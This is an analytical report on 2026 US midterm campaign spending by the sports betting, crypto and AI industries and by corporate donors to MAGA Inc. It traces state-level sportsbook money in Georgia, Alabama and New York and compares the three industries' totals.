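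State races are also cheap. In a Democratic primary for an open Georgia House seat in Atlanta, the companies' Democratic affiliate spent almost $354,000 on mailers for Kenn Collier, while his three opponents had raised between $8,000 and $11,000 each (Atlanta Civic Circle, 2026). Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores in one congressional primary was about 22 times the affiliate's spending on Collier.

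### From four companies to the state committees

DraftKings started Win for America with $2 million in November 2025. Three other companies joined it in 2026.

| Total given by | 31 March | 30 June | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DraftKings | $19.5 million | $34 million | $39.2 million |
| FanDuel | $19.5 million | $27 million | $27 million |
| bet365 | – | $5.5 million | $8 million |
| Fanatics | $4 million | $5.5 million | $6.5 million |
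| All four | $43 million | $72 million | $80.7 million |

DraftKings and FanDuel had given the same amount by the end of March, but FanDuel gave nothing after May. All four companies belong to the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group. Another member, BetMGM, hadn't given anything to the super PAC by late August, according to *Sports Betting Alliance Members Betting On Georgia* (Dorson, 2026). The $72 million the super PAC had received by the end of June is nearly all of the $76 million that Public Citizen attributed to betting companies for the same period.

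Win for America copied Fairshake's structure, with one affiliate for each party. By the end of September it had sent $56.5 million to American Conservative Fund, which supports Republicans, and $20.2 million to American Future, which supports Democrats. The affiliates pay for some campaigns themselves and fund committees in individual states. American Conservative Fund sent $9.9 million to a committee in Georgia and $3.5 million to one in Texas. Sports betting is illegal in both states.

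Unlike Fairshake, the network didn't save much for later. By mid-October, American Conservative Fund had spent $57.3 million and American Future $17.4 million (Hughes, 2026, *DraftKings, FanDuel-backed super PAC spending $8M to sway New York legislative races*). Those sums add up to nearly all the money Win for America had passed on, although the state committees may still have had some of it.

The gifts from bet365 raise a legal question because the company is British. Federal law bans foreign nationals, including foreign companies, from giving money in federal, state and local elections. But FEC rules allow a foreign company's American subsidiary to give if it is organised under American law and has its main place of business in the United States. The subsidiary must use money it earned in the country, without funding or reimbursement from its parent, and only American citizens or permanent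 residents may take part in the decision to give. A super PAC's filings name the donor but don't show who made that decision, and the FEC lacked the quorum to investigate during the campaign.

### How Popular Information reached $136 million

Win for America's donors are easy to look up, but the candidates it helped are harder to identify because its affiliates' federal filings describe most of their spending only as "non-federal" media production and placement, without naming a candidate. To find out where the money went, Legum (2026), in *Online sportsbooks bet $136 million on state politics during 2026 midterms*, searched the campaign finance records of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. His newsletter, Popular Information, also used records from the FEC, the Internal Revenue Service and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

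The investigation, published on 16 November, found that online sportsbooks had spent at least $136 million in 36 states. They supported or opposed 948 candidates, mostly through committees, trade groups and parties, and promoted a ballot initiative.

The $136 million includes the roughly $80 million in Win for America's filings. Legum found that DraftKings gave $56.2 million directly and FanDuel $41.8 million, which is more than either gave to Win for America. Adding those extra gifts and the Sports Betting Alliance's own spending accounts for almost the whole total:

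| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four companies to Win for America, through September | $80.65 million |
| DraftKings to other groups and campaigns | $17.05 million |
| FanDuel to other groups and campaigns | $14.8 million |
| Spending by the Sports Betting Alliance | $21.7 million |
| Total | $134.2 million |

The second and third rows are the companies' direct gifts minus what they had given Win for America by September. If either company gave Win for America more in October, some of this money belongs in the first row, but the total stays the same. Other companies' gifts could explain the remaining $2 million or so. About $55 million therefore bypassed Win for America, and a count limited to federal super PACs would miss most of it.

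Of the $136 million, $107 million went toward candidates, compared with about $4 million in 2024, when the industry spent nearly all its political money on a ballot initiative to legalise online betting in Missouri. The other $29 million in 2026 presumably includes spending on a similar Nebraska initiative, which DraftKings and FanDuel promoted, according to Legal Sports Report's *Sports Betting Companies Pour Cash Into Potential Expansion States*.

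A Pennsylvania primary shows why Legum needed the FCC's records. Chris Gebhard, a Republican state senator, had helped remove a tax increase on online sports betting from the state budget. The Sports Betting Alliance then ran ads thanking him and the Senate majority leader for "standing with PA sports fans and against raising taxes" (Spotlight PA, 2026). It spent less than $20,000 on ads thanking Gebhard on Meta's platforms.

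When Clovis Crane challenged Gebhard in the primary, American Conservative Fund paid for a much larger campaign through a committee called Win for Pennsylvania. The committee doesn't break down its spending by candidate, but television stations report political ad sales to the FCC. Legum used those filings to identify $654,835 of broadcast ads for Gebhard and against Crane. The committee also spent up to $99,000 online. Crane's whole campaign raised about $550,000.

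Neither the television ads nor the online ads mentioned gambling. The television ads praised Gebhard's support for President Trump and the border wall. One online ad attacked Crane for failing to support Trump in Republican primaries, but Crane was a registered independent at the time and couldn't vote in them. Gebhard won by 35 points, so he probably didn't need the help. But other legislators could see that the industry spent more than $700,000 on re-electing someone who had done it a favour.

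The industry also gives money directly to candidates in state races, which the federal ban on company donations doesn't cover. In Virginia, five Republican senators joined Democrats in supporting a bill to legalise online casinos, which failed. The Sports Betting Alliance afterwards gave each of the five $100,000, according to Dorson.

### Georgia

Georgia is the largest state without legal sports betting after California and Texas. Its legislators have tried to legalise it at least five times since 2018. The latest attempt, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Resolution 450*, would have let voters decide in November 2026 whether to amend the state constitution. It would have set aside 15% of the first $150 million in annual betting taxes, or at most $22.5 million a year, for preventing and treating gambling problems. The rest would have gone to pre-kindergarten and other education programmes.

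A companion bill set the tax at 27.5% of the sportsbooks' adjusted income, offered 16 licences and banned "prop" bets (bets on something other than the final result) on college sports (Legal Sports Report's *Georgia Sports Betting Fails To Cross Over After Unexpected Opposition*).

The resolution needed 120 votes in the state House on 6 March and got 63, with 98 against. Some opponents wanted more gambling. Georgia Recorder (2026) reported that Al Williams, a Democrat, turned against the resolution because his party had no say in how the state would divide the money. Alan Powell, a Republican, wanted destination resorts that would bring in gamblers from other states. Others had moral or religious objections to betting or feared it would exploit addicts.

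The industry had begun spending on Georgia's legislative races before the vote. By the end of June it had spent $12.3 million on them, nearly half of all reported independent spending on the state's elections (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). American Conservative Fund's Georgia committee accounted for $8.5 million of that and American Future for $3.4 million.

The industry favoured candidates in 34 races, and all but two of those candidates won or reached a runoff. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted these results in May and thought the money probably wasn't decisive in most of the races. Many of the candidates were in little danger of losing. The Republican committee helped Jon Burns, the Speaker of the House, and Jason Anavitarte, the Senate majority leader, who both won their primaries with at least 80% of the vote.

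Some of the candidates did not support the industry's main goal. American Future spent about $319,000 on Bentley Hudgins and $173,000 on Senator Kim Jackson, whose challenger had raised only $5,500. Hudgins and Jackson, both Democrats, had long opposed legal gambling and said they were surprised by the spending.

Jackson told Atlanta Civic Circle that the group wanted to show its funders that it picks winners, which fits its choice of safe candidates. The group may also have hoped for goodwill from people who were going to be in the legislature anyway.

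The industry's money is more likely to have mattered in the Democratic primary for House District 117, south-east of Atlanta. Mary Ann Santos, the incumbent, had voted against the resolution because she thought it lacked proper safeguards. American Future spent $311,000 opposing her and supporting Kim Thomas Smith, one of four challengers. Santos was the only sitting legislator to face a runoff, which she lost by 3,832 votes to 531, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2026).

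That is $71 for every ballot in the runoff, though the spending came before the first round. The many ads may have turned voters against Santos, but an incumbent who gets only 12% of the vote probably had other problems too. The industry failed to remove Charlice Byrd, a Republican who had voted the same way. She kept her nomination after American Conservative Fund spent tens of thousands of dollars against her.

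The industry spent far less in the general election. From August to October, American Future spent $443,000 on Democrats in Georgia, while a Meta-funded group spent $612,000 on Republicans (Wickert, 2026, *Outside groups spend millions on Georgia legislative races*).

Democrats then won every statewide executive office and were on course for their first House majority in 22 years (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, in *Democratic rout reshapes Georgia’s political landscape*). The House Democrats nominated Carolyn Hugley, a sponsor of House Resolution 450, for Speaker. The new governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to legalise casino gambling and spend the tax revenue on pre-kindergarten, according to Groves (2026), in *Could 2027 be Georgia’s year for legalized gambling?*

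The industry's prospects in Georgia have improved, but mainly because of a Democratic victory that its money did little to produce. The Republican committee accounted for about 71% of what the two committees spent in the first half of the year. The industry still needs Republican votes, because a constitutional amendment requires two-thirds of each chamber. *Consensus or conflict?* (Bluestein, 2026) reports that the two parties will share control of the legislature in 2027. Even if legislators agree that year, the earliest possible referendum is in November 2028, because Georgians vote on amendments only in even-numbered years.

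### Alabama

Alabama has no legal sports betting and no state lottery. In 2024 its House passed a plan for a lottery, sports betting and up to ten casinos. The Senate removed sports betting and limited casinos to tribal land, and a final version failed there by one vote. Another proposal in 2025 had too little support to pass. Legalisation needs approval from three-fifths of legislators and then a majority of voters, and the Senate has been the main obstacle (Alabama Political Reporter's *DraftKings, FanDuel-backed PAC scores big wins in Alabama primaries*, 2026).

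No betting bill was close to passing in Alabama in 2026, so the industry tried to change who would vote on the next one. American Conservative Fund spent more than $9.3 million on 17 candidates in the state's Republican primaries on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, FanDuel Amass Pro-Gambling Wins in Alabama Primary* (2026) found that no other group spent as much on the state's elections that day. At least 12 of the 17 candidates won outright.

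The group's most expensive race was for a Senate seat in Mobile, where it spent more than $2.2 million, nearly a quarter of the total, supporting Doug Harwell, a businessman. He lost to Rusty Glover, a former senator. Still, the last serious bill fell one vote short in the Senate, so replacing even one or two opponents could matter a great deal to the industry. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 12 winners replaced opponents.

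Sports betting was still illegal in Alabama when the football season began in September. In the opinion column *The Democrats have leverage in the Alabama Legislature*, Moon (2026) expects gambling to be the biggest fight of 2027, with about $1 billion a year in state revenue at stake. Republicans control the legislature but disagree sharply about gambling, so their leaders may need Democratic votes to pass anything. Democrats gained a few seats in November and plan to ask for something in return. The industry spent all of its $9.3 million on Republican primaries, but Democrats may decide whether a bill passes, as they did in Georgia.

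### New York

New York already allows mobile sports betting. In the 2026 fiscal year, New Yorkers bet $26.3 billion on their phones and lost nearly $2.6 billion. The industry wants to protect this business and expand it. Legislators have debated bills that would restrict betting ads and require stronger age checks. The companies also hope the state will legalise online casinos and possibly prediction markets.

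Gambling companies gave $8 million to a super PAC called New York Future, $5.5 million of it between May and early October. The group supported 17 Democratic incumbents in a state where Democrats control both chambers of the legislature. It spent nearly $1 million on Chris Ryan, who represents suburbs of Syracuse, and more than $660,000 on four legislators from Long Island. None of the four sits on a committee that oversees gambling. The group's ads didn't mention betting, and neither did its website, which promised to work on housing, healthcare and gun violence.

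Hughes found that many of the 17 had won their seats narrowly or recently taken them from Republicans. Kwani O'Pharrow, for example, won by one percentage point in 2024, and New York Future spent more than $211,000 on him. He learned of its support from a reporter. In Georgia, by contrast, the industry favoured safe seats. An incumbent who fears losing has more reason to be grateful for help. The group backed no Democrats running against sitting Republicans, which would have risked angering those legislators.

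Nobody seems to have published how many of the 17 won in November. If most did, that would be little evidence that the ads worked, because all were incumbents in a very good year for Democrats. A better test will be whether the next legislature passes the advertising and age-check rules or allows online casinos, but the companies also lobby legislators directly, so it will be hard to tell how much the campaign money helped.

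In all three states, the industry gave most of its money to the party that controlled the legislature at the time. That makes sense for companies that want a particular bill and don't mind which party passes it. The approach worked out badly in Georgia only because party control of the House changed.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket compete with the sportsbooks but want different rules. They run prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 if a football team wins works much like a bet on that team. But the companies say their contracts are swaps, a type of financial product that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates. If courts agree that only federal rules apply, prediction markets can offer sports contracts without a state gambling licence, even where sports betting is illegal.

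Many states say the contracts are gambling and fall under state law. In a July 2026 letter, 44 state attorneys general called prediction markets a "new form of casino". The federal commission has taken the companies' side and sued states that tried to enforce their gambling laws. Federal judges have disagreed, and the dispute is heading toward the Supreme Court (OpenSecrets' *Kalshi leads prediction markets’ $3 million effort to fight off state regulations*, 2026).

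Kalshi, Polymarket and their trade group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets, had spent at least $3 million on federal and state lobbying and campaign contributions in 2026 by the time of OpenSecrets' count. That is about 2% of the $136 million that sportsbooks spent on state elections, and the share for elections alone must be smaller because the $3 million includes lobbying.

In the first half of the year, Kalshi gave $147,500 to the Republican Attorneys General Association and $170,000 to its Democratic counterpart, groups that help elect the officials leading the fight against prediction markets. The companies have also hired political operatives from both parties in Washington, according to a report by the advocacy group Demand Progress, covered in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog report says Kalshi, Polymarket spending millions to sway Washington* (2026).

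The difference in spending partly reflects what each side needs. A sportsbook can't open in Georgia until legislators and voters change the law, so it has a reason to spend on dozens of legislative races. Prediction markets are already operating and have a federal regulator's support, so the courts matter more to them than any one legislature.

DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics have also started their own prediction markets to reach customers in states where they can't run a sportsbook. This puts them in an awkward position with state gambling regulators, many of whom oppose these products, but it gives them another way to make money if the legislators they supported still refuse to legalise betting.

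Some in the industry hope that prediction markets will speed up the legalisation of sports betting, because states can't tax sports contracts the way they tax licensed betting. Dustin Gouker, a gambling industry consultant, told Axios he was "pretty skeptical". Georgia's House had rejected sports betting a month earlier, when residents could already trade sports contracts on Kalshi.

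## Corporate gifts to Trump's super PAC and from other industries

MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, isn't tied to any one industry, but companies gave it more than they gave any industry's own super PAC. Through March 2026, it had received $120.6 million from companies, compared with $82.6 million for Fairshake, by Claypool's count. In late October, Public Citizen put MAGA Inc.'s share of all company gifts at 19%, according to Common Dreams. That share equals about $140 million.

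The share had been 23% in March. Companies gave roughly another $220 million between the two counts, but only about $20 million of it went to MAGA Inc. MAGA Inc. therefore received most of its corporate money at least seven months before the midterms.

### Who gave to MAGA Inc.

The table lists the nine largest company donors through March and some of the largest personal gifts, which the corporate count leaves out.

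| Donor | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto.com, a crypto exchange | $35 million | Company |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | $25 million | Personal |
| Diane Hendricks, a billionaire Republican donor | $25 million | Personal |
| Jeff Yass, an investor in TikTok | $16 million | Personal |
| Energy Transfer, a pipeline company | $12.5 million | Company |
| Kelcy Warren, who runs Energy Transfer | About $12.5 million | Personal |
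| Konstantin Sokolov, a private equity investor | $11 million | Personal |
| Extremity Care and Buco One, related health products companies | $7.5 million | Company |
| United Wholesale Mortgage | $5.8 million | Company |
| Blockchain.com | $5 million | Company |
| Tools for Humanity | $5 million | Company |
| UnitedHealthcare | $5 million | Company |
| Elon Musk | $5 million | Personal |
| Gemini | $4.4 million | Company |
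| Reynolds American, a tobacco company | $3 million | Company |

The figure for Warren comes from the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026), which reports that he and Energy Transfer gave a combined $25 million. Public Citizen's count includes only the company's half.

MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December 2025, including $56 million from Brockman, Crypto.com and Sokolov (Singh, 2026, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*). Of that $56 million, only Crypto.com's $20 million came from a company.

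Companies supplied about 35% of the $342 million that MAGA Inc. had raised by the end of March. Billionaires had given it $89 million by 1 March, more than they gave any other group (Fortune). MAGA Inc. also received more than $21 million in 2025 from Securing American Greatness, a dark money group whose donors could include companies.

### Why a company would pay a president's group

Donors to Fairshake or Win for America can judge the group by how the politicians it supported vote on issues affecting the donors' industry. MAGA Inc. backs Republicans whom Trump wants to win, regardless of their views on pipelines or stablecoins, so a company can't expect its gift to help elect politicians who share its position on any particular issue.

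The president appoints the heads of federal agencies, and those agencies can write rules, drop lawsuits and approve products without a vote in Congress. A company that needs a decision from an agency may care more about the president's goodwill than about a few seats in the House.

The size and timing of the gifts fit this explanation. MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and the end of 2025, five times the previous record for a president's super PACs in the year after an election. Groups supporting Joe Biden set that record with $57 million, when he was expected to run again. The Constitution bars Trump from another term, and the Brennan Center pointed out in February that MAGA Inc. had no public plan for the money. By then it had spent $1.7 million on one special election in Tennessee. A company that only wanted Republicans to keep Congress could have given to the party's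 established super PACs.

Some donors probably just wanted to help Trump's party. Hendricks and Yass had given heavily to conservative causes for years, and MAGA Inc. eventually spent its money on the midterms. A company may also give because it fears being the only one in its industry that hasn't given.

Trump has encouraged donors to see MAGA Inc. as his. Federal law bars officials from controlling super PACs, but he has repeatedly called the group's funds "my money", according to a *New York Times* report cited in Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026). A watchdog group complained to the FEC about those remarks. A MAGA Inc. spokesperson called the complaint "frivolous", and the commission had no quorum to decide it.

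The companies' giving also differs according to who regulates them. Ripple and Coinbase, which wanted Congress to pass a law, gave nearly all their political money to Fairshake. Crypto.com gave MAGA Inc. $35 million of the $38.6 million it donated and sent most of the rest to other Republican groups. FanDuel and DraftKings, whose business depends on state legislatures, had given MAGA Inc. nothing by the end of March, but FanDuel gave $500,000 each to two Republican and two Democratic groups that support their parties' candidates for Congress.

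### Gemini's $10 million and the dropped case

In June 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Gemini, the Winklevoss twins' crypto exchange, alleging that Gemini had misled the agency in 2017 about how easily traders could manipulate a planned bitcoin futures contract. Gemini settled on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. It paid a $5 million penalty and accepted a permanent injunction.

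In 2026 the agency joined Gemini in asking a judge to cancel the settlement. It reviewed the evidence, its own tactics and changes in federal policy, and concluded that the complaint "should not have been filed", according to The Block's *CFTC says it shouldn't have sued Gemini*. The twins had reportedly lobbied for this.

On 19 June, less than a month after that request, MAGA Inc. received $10 million in bitcoin. *Crypto Investor Twins Gave MAGA Inc. PAC $10 Million After Regulatory Win* (Brewster, 2026) credits $5 million to each brother, while Reuters attributed the money to the company Gemini Trust. If the company was the donor, the $10 million would be about half of what companies gave MAGA Inc. after March. MAGA Inc. disclosed the gifts on 20 July in its monthly report.

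Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns for limits on political money, told Brewster that "nothing says thank you" like a huge gift to a super PAC after a favourable decision. He thinks such donors also hope for better treatment next time.

Gemini Trust had given MAGA Inc. $4.4 million by the end of March, before the agency acted, so that money could have influenced the decision. The June gift came afterward and could have influenced the decision only if someone had promised it beforehand. Nobody has produced evidence of such a promise.

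Regulators might have dropped the case even if the twins had given nothing, since under Trump they have been far friendlier to crypto companies in general. Testing that would require comparing Gemini's treatment with that of similar companies that didn't donate. The penalty also can't have been the whole motive for the gift, which was twice as large. Getting rid of the injunction and the public record of wrongdoing may have been worth more to Gemini, or the twins may have been pleased with Trump's policies.

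In October, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to cancel the settlement, even though Gemini had won the CFTC's support for canceling it (Faridi, 2026, *Federal Judge Rejects Gemini And CFTC Joint Bid*).

### Pardons, appointments and early gifts

Trump pardoned relatives of two individual donors. Elizabeth Fago gave MAGA Inc. $1 million, and weeks later Trump pardoned her son, Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes. Isabela Herrera, a banking heiress, gave $3.5 million. Trump pardoned her father, who had pleaded guilty in a case about alleged bribes to the governor of Puerto Rico.

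The evidence that donations influenced the outcome is stronger in the Walczak case than in the Gemini case because it doesn't rest on timing alone. The Brennan Center found that Walczak's pardon application mentioned his mother's political donations, so whoever wrote it evidently thought they would help. That doesn't prove they did, but a pardon benefits one person and the president alone decides on it, so a general change of policy is a less plausible explanation than in the Gemini case.

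Trump also appointed several large donors to government posts. Benjamin Landa gave $5 million and became ambassador to Hungary, and Jared Isaacman gave $2 million and became head of NASA. Presidents of both parties have long appointed donors as ambassadors, though gifts as large as Landa's are less common.

Timing is even weaker evidence of influence in the case of Energy Transfer. The company and its chief executive stood to gain from looser rules on oil and gas, but Trump had campaigned on loosening them, and the whole industry benefited, including companies that gave nothing. Tools for Humanity and UnitedHealthcare each gave $5 million between the 2024 election and the inauguration, before Trump could make any official decision, so their gifts look more like attempts to start on good terms with him.

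A donor who gives money in the hope of a favor, or in thanks for one, hasn't made the kind of exchange that the Supreme Court now regards as corruption, even if both sides understand what the money is for.

### Where MAGA Inc.'s $471 million went

MAGA Inc. spent about $471 million over the cycle, more than $170 million of it in the final three weeks, and had less than $3.5 million left by 23 November (Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*). Even before most of that late spending, PBS News' *Trump's political groups spend nearly $277 million in late midterm blitz* (2026) had called the outlay unprecedented for a sitting president.

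MAGA Inc. gave about 69% of the $471 million to two affiliates. No Going Back PAC, formed in September, got $265 million, and Safety & Affordability PAC got about $61.5 million. Both bought advertising in House and Senate races. MAGA Inc. spent the rest on its own ads, polling, field work, text messages and small gifts to other Republican groups.

MAGA Inc. reported $44.1 million of independent expenditures in House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*. It spent $30.1 million of this against James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race, and $7.5 million supporting his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton.

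Only 1% of MAGA Inc.'s general-election spending in decided races backed the winner, compared with 50% for Fairshake. But about 85% of MAGA Inc.'s direct spending went to a single race, and the 1% figure excludes the $326.5 million it sent to its affiliates. It also spent in hard races in a very bad year for Republicans, who will face 56 Democratic senators and the largest House majority since 1990.

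Some of the money went to support candidates whom the industries' own groups also backed. In late October, MAGA Inc. paid a digital advertising firm $31 million for ads supporting a long list of Republicans. Jon Husted, the crypto groups' candidate in Ohio, and Aaron Flint, whom Leading the Future backed in Montana, were both on the list and both lost.

Gifts to Trump's super PAC were money badly spent for companies that wanted a friendlier Congress, but those that wanted Trump's goodwill may still consider them worthwhile because he runs the executive branch until January 2029.

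### Koch, tobacco, cannabis and fossil fuels

Companies outside crypto, AI and betting gave $346 million by the October count, 47% of the total. MAGA Inc.'s donor list gives the best view of who they are. Claypool names 35 companies that gave it at least $1 million through March, $113 million in all:

| Industry | Amount | Largest donors |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | $54.7 million | Crypto.com, Blockchain.com |
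| Fossil fuels | $13.5 million | Energy Transfer, Continental Resources |
| Health | $12.5 million | Extremity Care and Buco One, UnitedHealthcare |
| AI and technology | $7 million | Tools for Humanity |
| Finance | $6.8 million | United Wholesale Mortgage |
| Tobacco | $5 million | Reynolds American, Altria, Juul |
| Firearms, property and private prisons | $5 million | Alpha Foxtrot |
| Private or unidentified companies | $4.5 million | EWB Services |
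| Food and farming | $4 million | Florida Crystals |

These sums follow Claypool's labels with one change. He lists Marathon Digital Holdings, which gave $1 million, under fossil fuels, but it mines bitcoin.

Many of these companies depend on federal decisions. The Food and Drug Administration decides which vaping products Reynolds, Altria and Juul may sell, and pipeline companies need federal permits. None of these industries set up anything like Fairshake. Giving to an existing fund was simpler, and a few million dollars was enough to make a company one of its larger donors.

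Cannabis companies also gave during the cycle. They have a similar reason to court the president, because his administration can change how strictly federal law classifies marijuana. Claypool doesn't identify any of the 35 as a cannabis company, so the cannabis industry's gifts to MAGA Inc. by March were probably under $1 million each or came through other committees.

MAGA Inc. had received about $58 million from companies outside crypto and AI by the end of March. That equals about a quarter of the $223 million that companies outside crypto, AI and online betting had given to all groups by then.

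Koch, the industrial conglomerate, gave $20 million. The money probably went to Americans for Prosperity, the conservative group associated with the Koch brothers, which Public Citizen named as one of the three main recipients of new company money between April and June. If so, Koch alone supplied about a quarter of the $79 million that other industries gave in those months, and its gift supported a political network with its own long-standing programme rather than Trump or a single industry.

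### The record without crypto, AI and betting

Without the three industries, company gifts in 2026 would not have broken the overall record. Other companies gave $346 million, 25% less than the $461.5 million that companies gave in 2024. Gifts from the last weeks of the campaign are unlikely to close the gap of about $116 million, because other companies added only $44 million between the August and October counts.

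It would still have been a record for a midterm. The $346 million is 88% more than all companies together gave in 2022.

Crypto, AI and betting companies nevertheless account for most of the growth since 2024. They gave $391 million this cycle. In 2024, crypto companies gave a little over $170 million, and the AI and betting industries gave very little to federal super PACs. The difference of about $220 million is four-fifths of the total increase.

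## How AI money compares with crypto and betting money

Crypto companies and their owners put more money into the 2026 elections than the AI industry or the betting companies on every measure in the table. AI ranks second on some measures and betting on others, depending on whether the measure includes personal gifts, nonprofits and state races.

| Measure | Crypto | AI | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
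| Company gifts to federal super PACs and hybrid PACs, through March | $189 million | $60 million | $46 million |
| The same, through June | $206 million | $62 million | $76 million |
| Spending on races for Congress, by 3 November | $170.5 million | $79 million | Almost none |
| Spending on candidates at all levels | At least $170 million | About $100 million | $107 million |
| Wider estimate, without unfilled pledges | $238 million | $211 million | $136 million |
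| Wider estimate, with pledges and leftover cash | $415 million | $347 million | $136 million |
| Share of campaign spending that helped Republicans | 74% | 36% | About 77% |

The figures for company gifts and congressional races come from published counts. The wider estimates are rough sums, and the gap between the two versions is a fair guide to their uncertainty.

### Company gifts

Betting companies overtook AI companies between April and June. 

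Public Citizen's October update counted $391 million from the three industries, $47 million more than in August. According to Win for America's filings, its four donors gave it another $8.7 million between July and September. That would bring the betting total to about $85 million and leave roughly $38 million of the increase for crypto and AI. AI companies would need to have given about $23 million of that to regain second place.

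Crypto's lead was probably larger than these figures show. Claypool found that companies had supplied only 60% of Fairshake's $135 million by March. But White traced nearly all of Fairshake's new money to three companies, including about $47 million from Coinbase and Andreessen Horowitz that Claypool did not count. If White is right, the March figure for crypto should be about $236 million.

### Money spent on races for Congress

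By the morning of the election, crypto committees had spent $170.5 million on 100 House and Senate seats, and AI committees had spent $79 million on 68, according to White. That averages $1.7 million a seat for crypto and $1.2 million for AI. Betting companies were hardly involved in congressional races. FanDuel and DraftKings gave about $2.5 million to groups that support their parties' candidates for Congress, and Win for America worked on state races.

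The two industries also spent at different stages, with most AI money going to primaries. Crypto groups put about $83 million, nearly half their money, into close general elections, according to the breakdown in White's review of the results. The two industries together spent $92.4 million on those races, so AI groups spent only about $10 million, an eighth of their total.

### A wider estimate for AI

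Totals for the industries' own committees leave out much of what their donors gave. Citation Needed's *Money flow*, a page of White's tracker, shows that crypto and AI donors had given $387.1 million by June. Of that, $215.8 million went to crypto and AI super PACs, and the rest went to candidates, parties and other groups.

The largest published figures for AI are these:

- Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $140 million.
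- Public First Action said it had raised $100 million.
- Meta put $65 million into state super PACs.
- AI donors had given $42 million that Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* listed under Donald Trump's name in July. Most of it must have gone to MAGA Inc., because nobody may give a candidate that much directly.

These add up to $347 million, but that is much too high as a measure of election money.

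Leading the Future's $140 million seems to include promised donations. White's tracker still showed $75.1 million in July, the same as in the March filings. On 2 November, the tracker ranked Leading the Future 13th among super PACs by receipts, one place behind Win for America (Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*). Win for America had received $80.7 million by the end of September, so Leading the Future can't have received much more than that. Some of the difference may have gone to its nonprofit, Build American AI.

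Much of Public First Action's $100 million was for education. Its super PACs had received about $29 million from all sources by the end of September, and only that money was clearly available for campaigning.

Using those smaller sums for the two groups lowers the AI total to $211 million. Without the money for Trump, it would be $169 million, not far from the Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million.

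The $211 million is the total given to the groups, which didn't spend all of it. AI companies had spent only a little over $20 million on state races by August, less than a third of what Meta alone had given. The estimate also leaves out the $10 million for California Leads, because part of it may already be in Meta's $65 million.

### The same estimate for crypto and betting

Fairshake had received $137 million by the end of July, and Digital Freedom Fund had at least $22 million. Fellowship PAC, which had announced $100 million, had received $11 million by the end of March. Claypool found that $10 million of that $11 million came from Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm that acts as banker to the stablecoin company Tether. First Principles Digital had raised another $1 million.

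Crypto companies also gave MAGA Inc. $56 million through March, and Gemini or its founders gave it another $10 million in June. That brings the total to $238 million. The total may be too low because Fairshake has a nonprofit, the Cedar Innovation Foundation, which doesn't have to disclose its donors (Citation Needed's *Networks*).

A more generous count of crypto money, comparable to the $347 million count for AI, comes to $415 million. It includes the $260 million that crypto committees had available for the midterms, $64 million of which Fairshake had left over from 2024. It also includes the gifts to MAGA Inc. and the $89 million that Fellowship had promised but not received.

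Press reports have mixed pledges and gifts in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025) estimated the crypto industry's funds from filings and public statements. Its total was slightly more than the oil and gas industry spent in the 2024 cycle, but presumably included Fellowship's $100 million.

The betting estimate needs less adjustment. Legum's $136 million already includes the money sportsbooks gave through Win for America, so adding that super PAC's receipts would count the money twice. Prediction markets would add at most $3 million.

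AI therefore ranks second in the wider estimate, up from third in the June count of company gifts. But AI groups spent slightly less on candidates than sportsbooks did, about $100 million at the federal and state levels compared with $107 million. The state part of the AI figure stops in August, so AI groups may have moved ahead by November.

Whether crypto or AI ranks higher depends heavily on which of the two industries Andreessen Horowitz is assigned to. White's tracker counts the firm as an AI company, so its AI total includes the $23.8 million the firm gave Fairshake. Moving that gift from crypto to AI would put AI ahead, at $235 million to $214 million. Counting the firm as a crypto company instead would move its $50 million for Leading the Future from AI to crypto, leaving AI with $161 million and crypto with $288 million.

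The wider estimates instead classify gifts to industry super PACs by the recipient's purpose. White's tracker can list a company under both AI and crypto, according to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*, so subtracting its AI total from its combined total doesn't give the crypto total.

### Who the donors were

All three industries relied on a few very large donors. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, had three main backers, and DraftKings and FanDuel gave 72% of the sportsbooks' $136 million.

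In July, Citation Needed's *Companies* attributed $199 million of AI money to 18 companies. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 82% of it. Andreessen Horowitz's share was 47%, and OpenAI's was 25%, or about $50 million, nearly all of which must be the Brockmans' personal gifts.

AI money differed from crypto and betting money more in the kind of donor than in the number of donors. Companies gave all the money raised by Win for America (betting) and nearly all the money raised by Fairshake (crypto), but individuals gave a third of the money raised by Leading the Future (AI). Public First Action, another AI group, has not disclosed most of its donors.

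### Congress and the states

Sportsbooks spread $107 million over 948 state candidates, an average of about $113,000 each. Crypto committees concentrated on Congress and spent 15 times that amount on the average House or Senate seat.

The AI industry divided its money, with Meta spending on the states while Leading the Future and Public First spent mainly on Congress. This split reduced the influence the money could have on each, and AI groups already had less to spend than crypto groups.

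### Which party the money helped

AI committees spent $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, while crypto committees leaned heavily the other way.

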